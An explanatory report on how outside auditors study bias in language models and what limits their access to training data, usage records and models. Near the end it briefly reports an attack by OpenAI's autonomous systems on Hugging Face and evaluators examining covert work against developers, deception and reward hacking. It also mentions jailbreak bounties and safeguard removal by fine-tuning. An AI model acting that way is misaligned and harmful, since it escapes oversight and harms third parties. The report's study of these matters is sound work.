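An auditor can measure a bias through an API and, with open weights, find internal features that drive it. But neither kind of access shows where the bias came from or how often the model harms people. The bias comes from the training data and what the developer did with it, while the number of people harmed depends on who uses the model and what they ask. Companies have records of training and usage but publish little of them.

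### Tracing a bias to its source

Suppose a hiring audit finds that a model favours applicants with Black-coded names. The model may have picked up the preference from web pages, or the developer may have added training examples to counter the opposite bias and overcorrected. The two causes would need different fixes, but the model's answers could be identical in both cases.

An auditor with access to the training data can look directly for the cause of a model's biased or harmful outputs. Casper and colleagues cite two studies, by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. To investigate bias in hiring, an auditor might count how often each group's names appear near words for skilled jobs, which could suggest a cause but not prove it.

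Auditors can also learn from labelling instructions, which developers give to the people they pay to write example answers and rate the model's own. If the instructions told raters to prefer "professional" English, an auditor who had read them would know to test for dialect bias. Knowing who the raters were helps too. Casper and colleagues note that an unrepresentative group of raters can be a sign of specific social biases that the model may have absorbed.

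Internal test results show which faults the developer already knew about, so an auditor can concentrate on others. If the developer tried to fix a fault, the auditor can check the fix by comparing the model before and after. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT by OpenAI's researchers, made a similar comparison. It scored four models for harmful gender stereotypes before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that steers a model towards preferred answers. On tasks such as writing stories and giving career advice, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

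### When a model has already seen the test

Unknown training data can also spoil the audit itself. BBQ, the bias test that Wang, Baumann and colleagues used to compare APIs with chat interfaces, has been public since 2022, so its questions and answers may be in the training data of any recent model. Researchers call this contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to a share s of the questions and would get a share a of unfamiliar ones right, its score is

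score = s + (1 − s) × a

If a model has memorised 40% of a test and gets 80% of unfamiliar questions right, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88%. Memorisation has raised its score by 8 points, which is about the difference between the best and worst of the seven systems on BBQ through the API.

Contamination can hide a bias completely. The right answer to many BBQ questions is that the scene doesn't give enough information. A model may have learned to give that answer for the published scenes but still rely on stereotypes when it gets a new one.

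An auditor with the training data could search it for the test questions and drop any matches from the test. Companies could also run this search themselves and publish the overlap, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed the overlap. Open weights rarely help, because most developers who release them keep the training data private.

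Without access to the training data, auditors can reword old questions and see whether the score falls, although the new wording may just be harder. They can also write new questions, but sending these through an API gives the company a copy. In paired audits, a model's earlier exposure to test material is less of a problem when researchers generate new candidates, as Gao, Jiang and Yan did, even if the model has seen the lists that supplied the names.

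### From failures per prompt to people harmed

To estimate how many dangerous answers people receive, an auditor has to multiply the failure rate for each kind of question by the number of times people ask it.

In the invented example below, two groups of users each send a chatbot 100,000 questions. For both groups, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2% of questions about symptoms and 0.1% of all other questions.

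| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Other questions | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Dangerous answers about symptoms | 200 | 800 |
| Other dangerous answers | 90 | 60 |
| Total dangerous answers | 290 | 860 |

A paired audit would send the same questions on behalf of both groups and correctly find no difference in treatment. Yet group B receives about three times as many dangerous answers, perhaps because its members find it harder to see a doctor. An auditor who didn't know the proportions of each kind of question and tested equal numbers of each would expect 1,050 dangerous answers per 100,000, which overestimates the rate for both groups.

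If a model gives 860 dangerous answers, fewer than 860 people may be injured, because some users will ignore the advice or check it with someone, and one person may ask the same thing five times. The company's logs seldom show what a user did next, so the company may not know the number of injuries either.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

Eloundou and colleagues had a large sample of what people ask ChatGPT, which academics lack. They used 1.1 million English prompts that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, wrote between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. "First-person fairness" in their title means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to a job applicant whom it assesses.

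The researchers removed personal information, then took the first message of each conversation and had OpenAI's models answer it again for users with different names. GPT-4o compared pairs of these answers without being shown which name went with which answer. It assessed whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

Chance alone can produce such pairs. One prompt asked for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time regardless of the name, the woman will get education projects and the man engineering projects in a quarter of the pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, much as the callback gap is b minus c.

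On a random sample of prompts, the net rate was below 0.1% for all the models Eloundou and colleagues tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks. For requests to write a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences by sex or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers, such as their accuracy or clarity.

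The results for race are less reliable, because GPT-4o's judgments of racial stereotypes matched human judgments less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons between Black-coded and White-coded names, and 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic-coded and White-coded names.

OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, a figure that no outside test would reveal. If the name makes a stereotyped difference in at most 0.1% of those chats, it does so in at most about 150 of every million chats overall.

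Eloundou and colleagues describe their results as "not directly reproducible" because the prompts are private. They published the system prompts they used so that others could apply the method through the API to public conversations. But the API can't fully imitate ChatGPT's Memory feature. For GPT-4o mini, the stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name was in Memory as when it was in the user's written profile. Someone who repeated the study through the API would therefore probably underestimate the effect of Memory by about half.

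The study compares answers to the same prompt under two names, so it can't detect the harm in the example of groups A and B, who ask different questions. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups differ in what they write about and how they write, and that they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they found. All the prompts were in English and came from paying customers, who may not ask the same things as other users.

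### What companies disclose now

In early 2024, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that leading developers shared no information about usage trends. Companies have since published more about how people use their chatbots, but little about harm. Later that year, Tamkin and colleagues published an analysis of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Eloundou and colleagues compare that analysis's approach with their own but note that the analysis does not focus on bias.

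The non-profit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews what 13 providers have made public. It concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but no one outside the companies knows how often most other kinds of misuse occur. An auditor could combine a published share of health questions with a measured failure rate, but could not do this separately for groups A and B.

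The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues divide the points into three parts:

| What the points cover | Points available | Average | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing | 34 | 9.2 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
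| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 13 | 5 | 28 |
| Use, impact and company policies | 36 | 17.8 | 18 | 7 | 33 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The average for use and impact was higher, but that part also gives points for published policies. Training data, computing, usage data and economic impact were among the least transparent topics in the index.

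The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, made many of the others stricter, and assessed some companies for the first time. But some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing some information. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

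IBM scored 95, including all 34 points for resources, so a company can disclose this information and remain commercially viable. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value documentation more than ChatGPT's users do. Companies that release open weights don't necessarily disclose this information. DeepSeek scored 32, and Alibaba, whose Qwen models academics use heavily, scored 26.

### Conversations that academics can collect

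Academics who want to study real use have to find conversations elsewhere. The easiest to get are public collections such as LMSYS and WildChat, which Eloundou and colleagues used for the examples they published. Researchers built both by offering free access to chatbots and recording the conversations with users' consent. People often use these sites to try out models, and someone who knows strangers may read the chat will probably not describe an embarrassing symptom. The sites also lack the hidden layers of a product like ChatGPT. Other researchers have used ShareGPT, a site where people posted their own ChatGPT conversations, but users tend to post the ones they find impressive or funny.

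Users can also download their chat history and donate it to researchers. These records come from the actual product and may cover years of use. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that developers support this kind of crowdsourced collection. But donors select themselves. Suppose 1% of users have received dangerous advice. If those users are three times as likely as others to donate, they will make up 2.9% of donors. If embarrassment makes them half as likely, they will make up 0.5%. The researcher sees only the percentage among donors and can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

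A user panel reduces this problem. Researchers recruit people to match the population on traits such as age, sex and ethnicity, then record their chatbot use for several months. They can also ask participants what they did after reading the chatbot's advice. But people who agree to months of recording may differ from those who refuse, and they may ask fewer private questions while being recorded. Panels are also too small to measure rare harms. If 1,000 people each have 100 conversations, the panel records 100,000. If one conversation in 10,000 causes harm, the panel will contain about ten harmful conversations, and only about one from a group that makes up a tenth of its members.

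### Why companies withhold the records

Companies have good reasons not to hand over chat logs, which contain details of people's medical problems, work and relationships. They also worry that disclosing how they train models would help competitors or help someone misuse or copy a model. Harrington and Vermeulen found that leading developers withheld training data for competitive reasons and because of legal and reputational risks. Anthropic, for example, settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, according to Wan and colleagues.

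OpenAI's own study suggests a way to protect users' privacy. Software removed personal details, a model read the private chats, and the researchers published only totals and general descriptions. A company could run an outside researcher's analysis the same way, provided it left out totals for groups so small that a reader could identify someone. The results would depend on the model used, and GPT-4o was poor at judging stereotypes about Hispanic users.

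Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect trade secrets and security. A company can give auditors an artificial version of its data, let them write and test code on it, and then run the code on the real records. It can also have auditors work on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts can require confidentiality, and laws can forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be less of a risk than a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

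These safeguards do much less to reduce legal and reputational risk. If an auditor finds pirated books in the training data, or a bias that the company knew about and ignored, the public has an interest in knowing. Some companies now give selected evaluators confidential access, but a company that expects bad news has little reason to volunteer its records to researchers who are free to publish.

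### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union can compel some of this disclosure. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so researchers can't yet use the law to obtain its records.

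Article 40 of the Act creates two routes to data. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect both to open for ChatGPT. Under one of them, Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study "systemic risks" or to judge whether the company's measures against them are adequate. These risks include harm to fundamental rights and to physical and mental well-being, so discrimination and dangerous health advice could qualify. A researcher might ask how many health questions ChatGPT receives in each language and how often it recommends emergency care. Under Article 40(5), a company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

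Article 40(12) gives researchers, including those at non-profits, a right to publicly accessible data without the vetting. This right is valuable for a site like Reddit, where most posts are public, but probably less so for ChatGPT, where most conversations are private.

Researchers have already used the law to study AI inside search engines and other large services. Harrington and Vermeulen report that the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot chatbot. AlgorithmWatch is now using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites.

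It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If regulators reject that argument, researchers might be able to get data on a question about chest pain only when ChatGPT searched the web for the answer.

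## Permission, price and selection

The Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to request data. For nearly everything else, outsiders who study a closed model depend on the company that sells it. The company writes the terms of use, sets prices and rate limits, decides which countries to serve and can close a researcher's account. It also chooses who gets free or deeper access. Academics still publish a great deal of work on closed models, but these conditions affect which tests they run and who can run them.

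### Terms of service and suspended accounts

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to people who use ChatGPT as individuals, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have their own version. Users may not extract output automatically, reverse engineer the models or bypass rate limits and safeguards. The ban on automatic extraction appears to cover the automated browsing that Wang, Baumann and colleagues used to compare ChatGPT with the API. OpenAI also reserves the right to enforce a rule later if it doesn't do so at once, so a researcher who has run an automated browser for months without trouble can't count on being able to continue.

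Another rule forbids using ChatGPT's output about a person to make decisions about their employment, credit or medical care. A recruiter who lets ChatGPT choose between real applicants is breaking it, so OpenAI could respond to a damaging hiring audit by saying that nobody should use ChatGPT that way. The audit would still be relevant to applicants whose recruiters ignore the rule.

The API has a separate contract, and OpenAI expects API customers to send requests from a program. The mid-2025 version bars them from reverse engineering the service, getting around usage limits and buying or selling API keys. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about the API and mentions bias among the problems it wants outsiders to help it understand. A paired hiring audit like the one by Gao, Jiang and Yan is therefore unlikely to break the API rules.

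Tests of harm are more likely to break them. To find out whether a model will write abuse about an ethnic group, an auditor has to ask for some. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that developers' policies ruled out generating hate speech and bypassing safeguards, with no clear exception for research. (Red teaming means looking for a system's faults by attacking it.)

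Longpre and colleagues know of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public interest research. They describe only one case, to protect the other researchers' anonymity. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who had found that its image generator reproduced existing works. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

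This evidence doesn't show how common suspensions are. It comes from informal discussions among researchers who went ahead with such work, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred. Longpre and colleagues add that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But a suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects that rely on the same account, and some researchers may choose milder tests to avoid that risk. Llama appealed to researchers partly because nobody could close their accounts for testing a downloaded copy.

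### Price, speed and location

A simple audit is cheap. At the rate Young and Matthews paid for short answers about pain treatment, $1,000 would buy about 2.5 million answers. Stronger models and longer answers quickly raise the cost. If each answer costs five cents, $1,000 buys 20,000, fewer than half the 48,048 requests that Gao and colleagues sent to each model.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, can matter more. At 50 requests a minute, 48,048 requests take 16 hours. At five a minute they take almost a week, so the model is more likely to change partway through. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers on the free tier must register a payment card before they can ask for a higher limit, even if they have a credit grant.

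Location can exclude a researcher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit their academic programmes to countries they support, and Anthropic won't provide API access in other countries even for research. Some academics in those countries turn to shadow APIs and risk testing the wrong model. Researchers who go without access may be the best placed to notice bias against job applicants from their own country, whom the model can still screen when they apply abroad.

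### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Both would cover research into any flaw in a system, including outputs that the usage policy normally forbids.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The promise would cover two American laws in particular. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical locks that protect copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues don't cite a lawsuit against an academic for testing a language model, but they note that OpenAI, in its defence against the *New York Times*,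 described the newspaper's tests of its models as hacking.

The technical safe harbour deals with account suspensions, which a promise not to sue wouldn't prevent. The company would try not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would also offer a transparent appeal and reinstate researchers it had suspended wrongly. Its access programme would have independent review of proposals, and the company could not reject research because it was against its interests.

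In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. Anyone could claim protection, whatever their employer, but would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules.

To tell researchers from attackers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or non-profits approve researchers and give them traceable API keys. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data.

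Companies can waive only their own claims, so the proposal wouldn't protect anyone from criminal charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but defined that research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability".

That definition explains why protection for security research doesn't reach most research on bias. Someone who breaks into another customer's account has found a security flaw, because the system should have kept them out. A researcher who finds that a model prefers White-coded names has only sent permitted requests and received ordinary answers, so the finding isn't a security flaw, though the model may be unfair. In 2024 the safe harbours that AI companies offered mostly covered security flaws.

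### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on models after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues considered the scope unclear. In a 2024 copy of the policy, OpenAI promised to protect research on "model issues" that followed its rules. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

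Supporters also went to the US government. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, made the case to policymakers, and a separate petition asked the US Copyright Office to exempt research on bias in generative AI from section 1201. The chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Office to extend its existing exemption for security research to AI safety. In October 2024 the Office recommended against the AI exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice. The Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms and that an exemption would not remove them. This reasoning fits the argument that researchers need protection from suspension as well as from lawsuits.

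The main new commitment since then is the voluntary Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January by HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support the researcher if someone else does. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page, the commitment covers tests of a model's behaviour and unintended outputs, which could include bias. HackerOne also holds that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith and can't withdraw protection afterwards.

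HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research has large gaps. Companies have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version does not change the scope of a company's programme, so a company can display the badge while still excluding model outputs. The commitments described by HackerOne and in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* concern legal claims, but a bias auditor is more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit.

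HackerOne hosts Anthropic's programme for security flaws, but Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 doesn't mention the AI safe harbour. The policy puts model responses out of scope and gives Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues criticised the same wording in 2024.

### Reporting a biased model

A researcher who finds a bias also needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. If a model underrates job applicants who write in a dialect, for example, both the developer and the vendors that build hiring software on the model need to know. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations behind its safe harbour.

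Companies' reporting programmes have grown but are still poorly suited to reporting bias. In March, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of some safety problems that are not security flaws. Its list covers attacks that hijack an AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways round account restrictions, but not bias. OpenAI may accept other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

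A callback gap would probably fail that test. The bias is a difference between two totals across thousands of pairs, so it can't be demonstrated with one conversation or removed with one correction. A useful report would have to include the whole set of pairs and a statistical test.

Companies also run programmes that invite people to attack a model's safeguards, but these restrict publication. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here means a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of questions about biological threats. Participants get free access to a test version of the model and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

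Secrecy makes sense for a method that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not for bias audits. Job applicants and regulators need the results, and publishing a gap in callback rates between groups doesn't help an attacker.

### Researcher programmes

The largest academic programme is meant for people who use AI in their research. In July 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, through which it plans to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access by the end of 2027. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a first group of 10,000 at selected institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris. Each approved researcher could invite four colleagues, who counted towards the total, so the first 10,000 places could go to as few as 2,000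 teams.

The offer has since become less generous. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that participants would get a year of access roughly equivalent to the $200-a-month Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, grants approved after 16 November provide three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to a year.

The table compares this programme with three that provide API credits. The company chooses the recipients in all four.

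| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Beyond ordinary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers in natural sciences, computer science, engineering and mathematics | Three ChatGPT Plus seats | Nothing announced |
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits who study responsible use, risks or effects on society | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Nothing; public models only |
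| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Nothing; public models only |
| Google, Gemini Academic Program | Academic researchers, including PhD students | API credits | Higher rate limits |

A computer scientist who audits bias could apply for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, but a sociologist or a lawyer could not, because their fields are not on the list of eligible disciplines. The free seats are of limited use for an audit because they provide ChatGPT but not API access. OpenAI may study how participants use ChatGPT and combine those records with public data.

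OpenAI's Researcher Access Program suits bias audits better because it covers effects on society. But OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to pay successful applicants, so someone who just misses a review can wait over four months. By then OpenAI may have withdrawn the model they planned to audit.

The published descriptions of the three credit programmes set no conditions on publication, but the companies keep control over access. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* says Google can grant or remove access at its discretion. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says the company can reject applications for any reason and doesn't give reasons, partly because it sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week.

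Participants in Anthropic's programme must follow the company's usage policy even when they study jailbreaks. Anthropic's two alternatives are the jailbreak programme with the non-disclosure agreement and, for close collaborators of its employees, a request to exempt an account. OpenAI likewise tells researchers to appeal if it suspends them.

The exemption for collaborators supports an older complaint reported by Longpre and colleagues, who described a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Companies have a good reason to trust people they know with dangerous tests. But if permission to run them depends on personal contacts, the public will hear less from critics without such contacts.

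Deeper access is even rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) credited Anthropic with giving employee-level access to one outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It also listed OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which OpenAI is now closing. Google and xAI had released weights only for models weaker than their best.

### Restricted releases in 2026

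Governments can also cut off researchers' access. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly after concerns about Chinese access to Mythos. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models on 12 June. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

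Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions on Anthropic's models, arguing that the restrictions weakened American cyber defences. Academics working on other subjects also lost access to the models. The interruption lasted 19 days, which is short compared with most research projects but could still interrupt an audit. The auditor would then have to check whether the model had changed when access was restored.

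Anthropic gives access to unreleased models only to a very small number of partners, who test them before release. Academics outside this group can start only when the public does, so they usually find a bias after employers and patients have begun to use the model.

### A research API

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed a way to give outsiders more access than ordinary customers get without releasing the weights. They reviewed the kinds of access used in published AI research and interviewed researchers about what access they needed.

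Researchers said they had dropped some projects because they couldn't get suitable access, including work on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Even when they could run an experiment, they often couldn't explain the result without knowing how the company had built and trained the model. Most evaluations needed only the ability to send the model prompts and collect its answers, preferably after fine-tuning it. Studies of a model's internal workings needed much more, including the ability to read and change its activations.

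Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a research API with five functions that ordinary APIs lacked or provided only in part. The table shows how each function applies to audits of bias.

| Function | What a bias auditor could do with it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model, its fine-tuning and its training data | Look for the source of a bias and check whether the model has seen the test | Most companies disclose little |
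| Log probabilities and a choice of sampling methods | Detect a difference between two candidates who both get a "yes" | Few or no log probabilities from the newest closed models |
| Stable versions that stay available | Repeat an old audit with a better method | Dated snapshots, which companies later retire |
| Fine-tuning, with details of the procedure | Test whether an employer's own training data makes a model biased | OpenAI is ending its self-serve service |
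| Families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or fine-tuning | Find out which stage of training changed the callback gap | Available for some open models |

Companies have moved away from the proposal on log probabilities and fine-tuning. Access to model families would be the most valuable addition for a bias auditor. With copies of a GPT model from each stage of its training, an auditor could see when a callback gap appears or changes direction, as auditors already can with OLMo.

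The five core functions don't include reading or changing activations, so a researcher could not use them to repeat Karvonen and Marks's test of whether a model relies on race. Bucknall and Trager expect access to activations to become more important if methods for studying a model's internals mature, but the researchers they interviewed disagreed about how likely that was. Karvonen and Marks's later results are a reason to add this access, at least for studying bias.

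### Misuse, privacy and copying

The companies' best argument for keeping control is that someone could use a research service to copy or misuse a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals now share information to detect competitors who train models on American models' answers. An academic audit can look like copying to the company, since one account sends tens of thousands of nearly identical requests. Sharing log probabilities increases the risk of copying, because they reveal more about a model than its text does.

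Fine-tuning carries a different risk, which is that users can remove a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues cite several studies in which outsiders did this through companies' own fine-tuning services. A company that offers the service to thousands of strangers has to expect some to try. Privacy is a strong reason to protect chat logs, but none of the five functions requires other users' conversations.

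These risks don't justify the same restrictions on every test. A competitor would learn very little from 48,048 yes-or-no answers, and a wrongly approved hiring audit would do almost no harm. But if a company wrongly approves a request for instructions on making a pathogen, an appeal or a lawsuit afterwards comes too late. A company could therefore exempt most bias research from suspension and give it higher rate limits, while still checking applicants carefully before allowing dangerous tests or fine-tuning.

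A research API would leave researchers dependent on the company, which would still own the servers and could withdraw the service. Bucknall and Trager propose offering the API's functions at least to "sufficiently trusted researchers" with relevant projects. If the company alone decided whom to trust, it could favour friendly researchers. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and non-profits approve researchers, which would reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that a company might accept only a few partners or leave out its critics.

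## Evaluators inside companies and audits required by law

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access to systems and records that API customers never see. These evaluators mainly study whether AI models might work against their developers or speed up AI research dangerously. Laws that require checks for bias, such as New York City's law on hiring software, apply to employers and software vendors rather than model developers, and the checks rarely cover the underlying model.

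### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside testers often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't learn by querying the model.

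After that incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to bring outside evaluators in-house. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require METR to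 remove sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

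METR could still publicly disagree in part with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers therefore get an independent judgment but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning. By contrast, Gao, Jiang and Yan had no inside information for their academic audit of hiring, but anyone can recalculate their callback gaps from the published counts.

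### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their assignments with METR's work at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task.

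| Evaluator | What it examines | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research | Six people with employee-like access; METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
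| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to checkpoints and monitoring records; METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; public report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

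Transluce has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also see selected tests, records of earlier training and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI had to approve each member of the team. OpenAI also decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

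Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the evaluators can also take disputes to that committee. Under this agreement, Transluce would therefore report a serious fault in an internal model to the committee but not to the public.

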